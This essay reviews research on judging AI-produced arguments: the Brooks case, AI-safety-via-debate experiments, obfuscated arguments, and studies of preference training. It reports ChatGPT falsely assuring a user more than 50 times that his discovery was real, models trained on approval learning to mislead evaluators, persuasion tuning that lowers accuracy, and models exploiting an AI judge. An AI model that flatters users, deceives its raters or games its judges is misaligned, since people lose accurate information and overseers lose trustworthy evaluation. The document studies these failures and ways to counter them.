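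Later criticism of the winning essays may be more informative than the prizes. Other philosophers will have an incentive to attack a prize-winning essay by an AI. If somebody finds a flaw that the judges acknowledge, that will be a well-documented case of a distinguished panel crediting a flawed argument. If nobody does, the essay will at least have survived more hostile reading than most journal articles receive.

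### A breakthrough that was not there

Outside universities, people often have to judge a chatbot's ideas by themselves while the chatbot tells them the ideas are good. One well-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* reconstructed his case from his full transcript in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025).

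In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. The conversation moved on to his speculations about numbers and time, which ChatGPT praised as groundbreaking. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, he and ChatGPT developed what they called "chronoarithmics", a supposed new mathematics in which numbers can emerge over time rather than being static. ChatGPT told Brooks it had used the theory to break a widely used form of encryption. Brooks concluded that the world's computer systems were in danger and wrote to warn security agencies and experts.

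Brooks was skeptical enough to ask ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the discovery was real. The claim could have seemed well tested to him, but every answer came from the same system in the same conversation, so the later reassurances added almost no evidence to the first. This was an extreme case of asking a second evaluator who shares the first one's mistakes.

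The mathematician Terence Tao looked at parts of the conversation for Hill and Freedman and noticed that the chatbot blurred the technical meanings of words with looser ones, which is a warning sign for a mathematician. The argument about old promises has the same fault, and Moore thought he had found it in Mill. A reader who knows only the everyday meaning of a word is unlikely to notice when an argument stops using the technical one.

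The experts Brooks contacted didn't reply, and he went on believing in his discovery. He stopped believing in it when he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, in a new conversation. Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero and explained that language models can produce convincing but false stories. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually said that the discovery was not real.

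One case cannot show how often this happens, and developers have changed their models a good deal since then. Brooks's belief was also easier to overturn than a philosophical one would be, because he thought he had a method for breaking encryption, and that could be tested. If a chatbot had persuaded him of a new theory of consciousness, no failed demonstration could have refuted it, and a second chatbot's disagreement would have been only another opinion.

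Hill and Freedman tested whether Gemini was simply the better judge by having it and Claude continue Brooks's original conversation from various points. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, so starting a new conversation probably helped Brooks more than switching to Gemini did. In the new conversation, Gemini read his description of the discovery without three weeks of earlier praise.

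## When two AIs argue opposite sides, does the wrong side win?

Allan Brooks stopped believing in his discovery when he described it to a second chatbot. Debate is a more formal way of getting a second opinion. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge decides who is right. The judge is usually a person who doesn't know the answer, or a weaker AI system. In experiments with human judges, the wrong side loses more often than it wins, but people who read a debate still chose the wrong answer 30% of the time in one recent study and 42% of the time in another.

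### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
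5. One system wins and the other loses, and training rewards each system for winning.

In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so that one debater has to defend a false answer.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never has to compare all the merits of Alaska and Bali, because each system attacks the weakest point in the other's case.

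The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the hypothesis is right, honesty is the winning strategy, and systems trained by debating each other should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

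They also give a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of those primes are below 500,000, which settles how many are above. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect players, the same method lets a judge with modest abilities settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that computers can solve with limited memory but perhaps enormous time.

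Bob can win this game only if he knows which half contains the mistake. It is reasonable to assume he knows this when the argument is about counting primes, but less reasonable when it is a long argument in ordinary language.

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, a computer program judged which handwritten digit a picture showed after seeing just six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one for 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar could argue for whichever false digit worked best. But neither debater could lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues admitted that someone could accept results like this and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, where people may not give up a mistaken first reaction.

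### Early experiments and the hidden text

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. Someone reading a chatbot's essay arguing for a philosophical conclusion is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

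The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Some also saw a short argument for each answer, written by a freelancer who had read the whole story. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, although quotations from the story did.

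The same group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in case the writers needed a chance to answer each other. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the quotations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither study had a consultancy condition.

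Debate did better when the judges could not see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from the hidden text and let the judge ask questions, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors with human consultants came from the consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can point to that evidence.

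In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, again with a hidden text, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that when the same experiments tested consultancy, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in the same year. On tasks with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal similarly found that debate helped on code and logic problems only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

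Hiding the text from the judge matters because quotations then give the judge new facts that nobody can deny. In one of Parrish and colleagues' stories, an alien ship captures some travellers, and the wrong answer was that the ship was taking them to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, so a debater who has read it can say so and challenge the opponent to quote a passage that does. If the judge already has the whole text, a debater can only offer a better analysis of it.

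Most philosophical arguments are like the case where the judge has the whole text. In the argument about old promises, for example, everything a reader needs to find the double meaning of "person" is already on the page. A debater could still help by pointing it out, but the judge has to understand the point and can't settle the matter by checking a quotation. The success of debates about stories the judge can't see is therefore weak evidence that debate would work for philosophy.

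### How often people still choose the wrong side

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 human judges about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as 3D-printed organs and "mirror" molecules. There was no hidden text. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

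The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since surpassed by newer ones, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy defending one of the statements.

The main result comes from 92 of the 507 judges, who each read one debate and then answered the same question again on their own. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 judges in the consultancy group, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

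| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Wrong after | 39 (42%) | 41 (51%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Debate corrected 19 people and misled four, which is good evidence that the true side had an advantage. But 35 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer kept it, even though an AI system had just argued for the right one. In total, 39 of the 92 people ended up with the wrong answer.

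The gain also looks better than it is because these judges started below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues had made the false statements plausible. The judges' final score of 53 out of 92 is not much better than guessing, since 92 coin tosses produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The final difference between debate (57.6%) and consultancy (48.8%) could also be due to chance with groups of this size. How people changed their minds is stronger evidence.

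Consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, but didn't make them more accurate on average. This looks like the false clarity that Nguyen describes. After a debate, people's confidence was at least somewhat informative about whether they were right. In a larger sample that also included people who later discussed their answers, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of 85 or more.

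Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improves people's understanding of the wider topic. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

### Judges who already have a view

People usually have an opinion before they hear a philosophical argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied the effect of prior beliefs using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They chose 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, and used GPT-4o as both debater and consultant.

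Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The mainstream group and the sceptics both gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Broadly correct views about a subject evidently did not protect people from a persuasive false claim about a detail.

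Most worryingly, in 140 consultancy sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one, only 49% of judges still gave the right answer afterwards. Among judges with mainstream views, 40% did. In a consultancy, nobody tells the judge what the consultant has left out. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, but in only 8.6% of their debates.

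These comparisons depend on the consultant being wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges in consultancies were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, and in 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant had been right three times in four and the judges had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly better than their 70% with debate. So an opponent is most useful when the AI is often wrong. If only 5% of a chatbot's philosophical arguments held up, as in the earlier illustration, readers who responded as these judges did would reach the right verdict about 40% of the time.

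Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right three times in four. Participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

### When the judges are AI systems

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate, so developers would like AI systems to do it. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates about as well as people did (69.8%), and better (up to 78.5%) when told to adopt a particular participant's background and beliefs.

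Carro and colleagues got mixed results with a wider range of AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The AI judges probably differed from the human judges partly because they already knew most of the answers. People began at 41% and had a lot to learn, while a model that begins at 85% has more correct answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could overturn. Some models also reacted to things unrelated to the arguments' content. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but 27% of the time when it came second. Its verdicts are therefore nearly worthless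 unless someone runs each debate in both orders.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. For human judges, they sorted the answers into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one person with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with 40 each, raised this to 65.3%, the best result of any method with human judges.

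Before the debate, the groups' confidence-weighted votes were right only 45.8% of the time. After it, they still chose the false statement in 25 of the 72 cases. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In the experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. If three such people make independent errors, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the groups' actual result.

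In another experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The AI panels show how discussion can make things worse. Because the models knew so many of the answers, Carro and colleagues told some of them to believe something false about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In a three-judge panel, two judges received one belief and the third received the opposite. All three read the debate, gave an answer and then discussed it for three rounds.

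When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Being right did not appear to make outnumbered judges more likely to keep their answer. Those with the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the true one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas. In these panels, outnumbered judges abandoned a correct answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time.

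The evidence that falsehood is more persuasive when the judges are all alike is weak. The gap between correct and mistaken minorities in uniform panels was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The reversal in diverse panels was significant only with seven judges. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that models may hold more firmly to a false belief than to a true one when instructed to hold it. And because the diverse panels varied both the models and the personas, it is unclear which of the two helped.

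The evidence for conformity is much stronger, and conformity alone is enough to cause problems. If a panel's members tend to make the same mistake, discussion will mostly lead dissenters to adopt the majority's view, so the members' errors will overlap even more.

### Debates about moral questions

The experiments above all used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closest to philosophy. In it, Carro, Mester and colleagues used 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion. They first asked four AI models for their view on each question several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

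All four models won more debates when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying, in the sense of arguing for something one does not believe, is harder than refuting a lie. But a model's view of a moral dilemma may be mistaken, so a procedure that favours sincere debaters could still favour the wrong answer.

A second test by Carro and colleagues complicates the result. They showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments in which a single model had argued both for and against its own view on a question, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to prefer the argument against the model's own view. It rated those arguments as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more criticism of the other side.

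So the kind of argument that won debates was not the kind that got higher marks for quality. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. The two tests also used different AI judges, which may have judged by different standards. Either way, grading philosophy by how clear it is and how much evidence it gives is risky, because a model can score well on both while defending a position that it rejects when asked for its opinion.

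The judge's own opinions probably mattered a lot too. When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, Haiku's verdicts on a given question agreed with one another about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. When the debaters took turns, Haiku favoured whoever spoke second, and the bias was significant in five of the six pairings.

A judge that mostly votes for the view it started with may be right to do so if the arguments are weak. Researchers can check this on factual questions, but they couldn't in this experiment, which also had no human judges. The experiment therefore cannot show whether debate leads to better moral verdicts.

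### Arguments too long to refute

Even with an impartial judge, an honest debater can lose to a bad argument if it is long enough. Irving and colleagues discuss a proof thousands of pages long, on mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The other, Bob, defends the lemma, and they narrow their disagreement to one inference that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues wondered whether a flaw could get past the judge because neither debater pointed it out. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious version of this worry, the problem of obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one, even when there is good reason to think it exists.

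Arguments of this kind already exist in ethics. Here is one with a hundred steps:

1. A year of torture for one person is very bad.
2. A year of very slightly milder pain for a hundred times as many people would be worse.
3. A year of pain slightly milder than that, for a hundred times as many people again, would be worse still.
4. And so on, until the pain is no more than a mild headache.
5. So mild headaches for some enormous number of people would be worse than a year of torture for one.

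Some philosophers accept the conclusion. But suppose that it is false, that exactly one of the hundred comparisons is wrong, and that "worse than" works like "heavier than", so the mistake can't be anywhere else. Alice presents the argument. Bob honestly replies that one of the comparisons must be wrong, but that he can't tell which because each looks as plausible as the next. If he guesses, he has a 1% chance of being right. Alice isn't necessarily hiding anything, since she may not know where the mistake is either.

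The judge can't rely on Bob's complaint, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a hundred-step argument with no mistakes. If the judge credits every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, the result will be false recognition, but rejecting them all would mean missing the good ones. Debate depends on lies being easier to find than to tell, and here they are harder to find.

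In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution they call prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge any estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

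Bob can now express a justified doubt without finding the flaw. In the torture example, he could give each of the hundred comparisons a 99% chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100), so Alice has not established her conclusion. To win, she would have to show that Bob's estimate for a particular comparison is wrong, and she can't do that if she can't tell the bad comparison from the good ones.

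But Bob could treat a sound hundred-step argument the same way. Even if Alice knows that every step is right, to prove it she would have to get the judge to distinguish a step that is 99% likely to be right from one that is certain. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance, but raising each step to 99.9% raises the whole argument to 90%.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that the true answer has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A case that rests on several independent pieces of evidence can be stable because it survives the loss of one, but a long argument that fails if any step is false is not stable. The guarantee also requires an estimator with abilities comparable to the prover's and a judge who gets the smallest claims right.

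Philosophers use both long deductive chains and arguments that combine separate pieces of evidence. A case for the consciousness of octopuses might draw on their behaviour, anatomy and evolution, and lose only some of its force if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. Long deductive chains would do badly under this procedure even when they are sound. That may be acceptable if it avoids crediting flawed arguments, but it would mostly disadvantage people who write long, careful proofs.

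### Debate without an answer key

Irving and colleagues wanted debate to work for vague and complicated questions as well as exact ones. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives examples ranging from solving algebraic equations to deciding which of two immigration policies is better for society. It is easy to see who won a debate about an equation, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. But a debater can win the immigration debate without being right, and the error may go unnoticed.

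Debate should carry over best to flaws that people recognise as soon as someone points them out. The bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, for example, sounds convincing until someone replies that a person can report a belief without sharing it. A debater with an incentive to make that reply would save the judge from having to think of it.

To use debate to evaluate philosophical arguments, people would have to change the question. In the experiments, one of the two statements was always true, so choosing the better side meant choosing the right one. Two AI systems arguing for and against free will could both use bad arguments, and the judge would still have to name a winner. A better debate would be about whether a particular argument is sound, with one system defending it and the other looking for flaws. The judge could then rule against the defender without accepting any view of free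 will.

The judge should also be able to say that neither side has made its case. Irving and colleagues would have judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. They recognise that debate would become useless if a debater could always succeed on hard questions by saying that nobody knows. In philosophy that answer would often be correct, so judges would need a way to tell when it was only an excuse.

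Debate is least likely to help when the disagreement depends on an intuition. Narrowing an argument down to a small step works for prime numbers because the judge can test the last number. At the end of a moral debate, the judge may have to decide whether it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge, and professional philosophers' answers to questions like that vary with the order in which they read the cases. The mathematical guarantees don't cover mistakes in these judgments because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. If every judge shares a mistaken intuition, the wrong side could win a debate that meets all the conditions of the proof.

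The experiments on factual claims allow a rough estimate of how often a credited argument would hold up if debate worked equally well for philosophy. Suppose again that 5% of the arguments hold up, and that a judge who has read a debate is equally accurate about good and flawed ones. About 7% of the arguments the judge credited would hold up at the 57.6% accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges, and about 11% at the 70.1% that Rahman and colleagues found. The figure was 17% for the lenient evaluator in the earlier example, who was right about four arguments in five.

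## Does training AI to please its judges make its errors harder to see?

The debaters in those experiments mostly had no extra training for the task. But developers had already trained the underlying chatbots on people's approval, and that training could change which mistakes are left for an evaluator to find. In some experiments, such training has made wrong answers more convincing without making answers more accurate, though researchers disagree about how well these results represent ordinary training.

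### How approval becomes the target

Preference training makes a model more likely to produce answers that human or AI raters approve of. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will prefer.
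4. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

Training an AI to please raters rewards correct answers when raters can recognise them, and otherwise rewards whatever raters rely on instead, such as fluency, confidence or agreement with their own opinions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the bias towards agreement from raters' choices to the reward and then to the model's behaviour.

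This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Suppose raters compare the argument about old promises with a clumsier but sound answer, and most of them miss the double meaning of "person". They choose the flawed argument, and training makes similar arguments more common, whether or not anything in the model represents them as flawed. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an interview about the mathematics of such failures, Emmons illustrates one with the example of his parents asking him to clean the house when he was a child. Parents who look only at the floor will reward a child who hides the mess as much as one who clears it away.

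But a higher false-positive rate does not prove that training has done harm. Suppose that of 100 arguments, 60 hold up, 30 have obvious flaws and 10 have hidden flaws, and that an evaluator rejects only the obvious flaws. The evaluator credits 10 of the 40 flawed arguments, a false-positive rate of 25%, and 86% of the credited arguments hold up. If training repairs all the obvious flaws, the false-positive rate rises to 100% because only hidden flaws remain, but 90% of the credited arguments now hold up. If training instead hides the obvious flaws, the false-positive rate is also 100%, but only 60% of the credited arguments hold up. An experiment therefore has to measure the share of credited arguments that hold up as well as the false-positive rate.

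### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure both directly, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a similar model wrote short programs.

Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated answers in the reading task. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training.

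Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
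|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so training can't have caused the rise by fixing the easy mistakes. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort.

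Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or contained obvious fallacies. After training, they were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

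### Was the experiment realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading task gave the model little chance to learn anything except persuasion. The reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the start of it, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that was not enough to answer the question.

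Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on chatbot votes with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that some programming problems had also been cut short, but doubted that this explained most of the programming result. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

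A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says many companies also shorten texts in training, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources.

I think the critics are right about factual questions, because a developer who has the source text would normally use it. But on a philosophical question, such as whether a person survives a change of character, a rater has no passage to consult and is in much the same position as a reward model that sees only the argument. Withholding the text from the reward model therefore makes Wen's experiment resemble training on disputed premises more closely than ordinary training on reading questions. The resemblance is imperfect, because Wen's model often lacked the information it needed to be right,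 whereas an AI and its raters can both check whether a philosophical conclusion follows from its premises.

Other evidence suggests that raters can become more satisfied as a model's language becomes less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, it also substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. But the experiment measured misleading language, which a careful evaluator might still have noticed.

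### Choosing the most persuasive reply

A developer can also optimise for persuasion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. They measured how far people's agreement with that position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

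One of their methods resembles writing 20 arguments and keeping the one that passes. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching that of a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

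Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any of the other persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so the model made about one claim every 20 seconds, too many for anyone to check while talking.

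Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This doesn't show that people ended up with false opinions, since a person can reach a reasonable view of a policy from bad evidence. The models were also instructed to persuade, unlike a chatbot asked for an honest opinion.

Philosophical arguments contain fewer claims that a fact-checker could check. If selection for persuasiveness similarly reduced their accuracy, the errors would probably be doubtful premises and overconfident inferences, which are harder to count. Conversation may add to the risk. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, so a philosopher who discusses an argument with the AI that wrote it may be easier to persuade than one who only reads it.

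### A model that graded its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) studied material much closer to philosophy in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They tested whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments also improves its moral judgment, using a small version of Google's Gemma 4 that rated its own output.

Researchers extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties as formalised. For each dilemma, an AI model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared every pair of arguments twice, once in each order, considering their logic, their rhetoric and how well they dealt with opposing views. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely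 to produce the kinds of argument that won.

The model had some skill at rating arguments. On pairs written by people, it gave the same verdict about two thirds of the time when the order of the arguments was swapped, and 78.5% of those consistent verdicts agreed with human ratings. The researchers then tested its moral judgment on material it had not seen in training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
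|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a hard dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive, but no better at resisting the user. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the user's premise because it is the easiest one to use. If a user asked whether a promise still binds the "different person" they have become, the model might give a firm and well-organised answer without questioning whether they are a different person.

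The model also used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because" and "though" less often. In philosophy, that style could lead to more overstated conclusions. But the model also used more words such as "may" and "might", so the researchers call it decisive rather than dogmatic.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of moral cases and showed that philosophers' verdicts are unsteady. This AI experiment shows that a model can improve on an order test without improving its judgment. Just showing the untrained model four worked examples reduced its order-dependent verdicts even further, to 2.1%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

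The results come from one small model, trained once with the main method and once with each of two variations. No human rated the model's arguments. The drop on the fable test is only about three points, and that test assumes each fable has one correct moral. Because the model graded itself in every run, the experiment can't show whether a separate judge would have rewarded the same style.

### Training against an opponent

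Adding an opponent to training might prevent some of this. In an early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate stories that the judge couldn't read in full, and the judge became more accurate. The strongest evidence so far comes from mathematics, where researchers can train a model on a judge's approval alone and then compare its answers with the correct ones.

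Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style problems, with a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF is preference training with an AI rater.) In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and voted on whether the answer was right. The model learned to exploit the judge, so the reward rose throughout training while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

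In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

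Kenton and colleagues found that the model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions, as raters often do in preference training, than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The model's skill at convincing the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. They think this may be because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

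In early debate runs, the critic learned to exploit the judge and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited its criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge by default without some such restriction. A short limit could be a serious handicap in philosophy, where explaining a subtle equivocation may take several paragraphs. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions, so recognising a flawed argument is evidently easier than convincing a weaker judge of the flaw.

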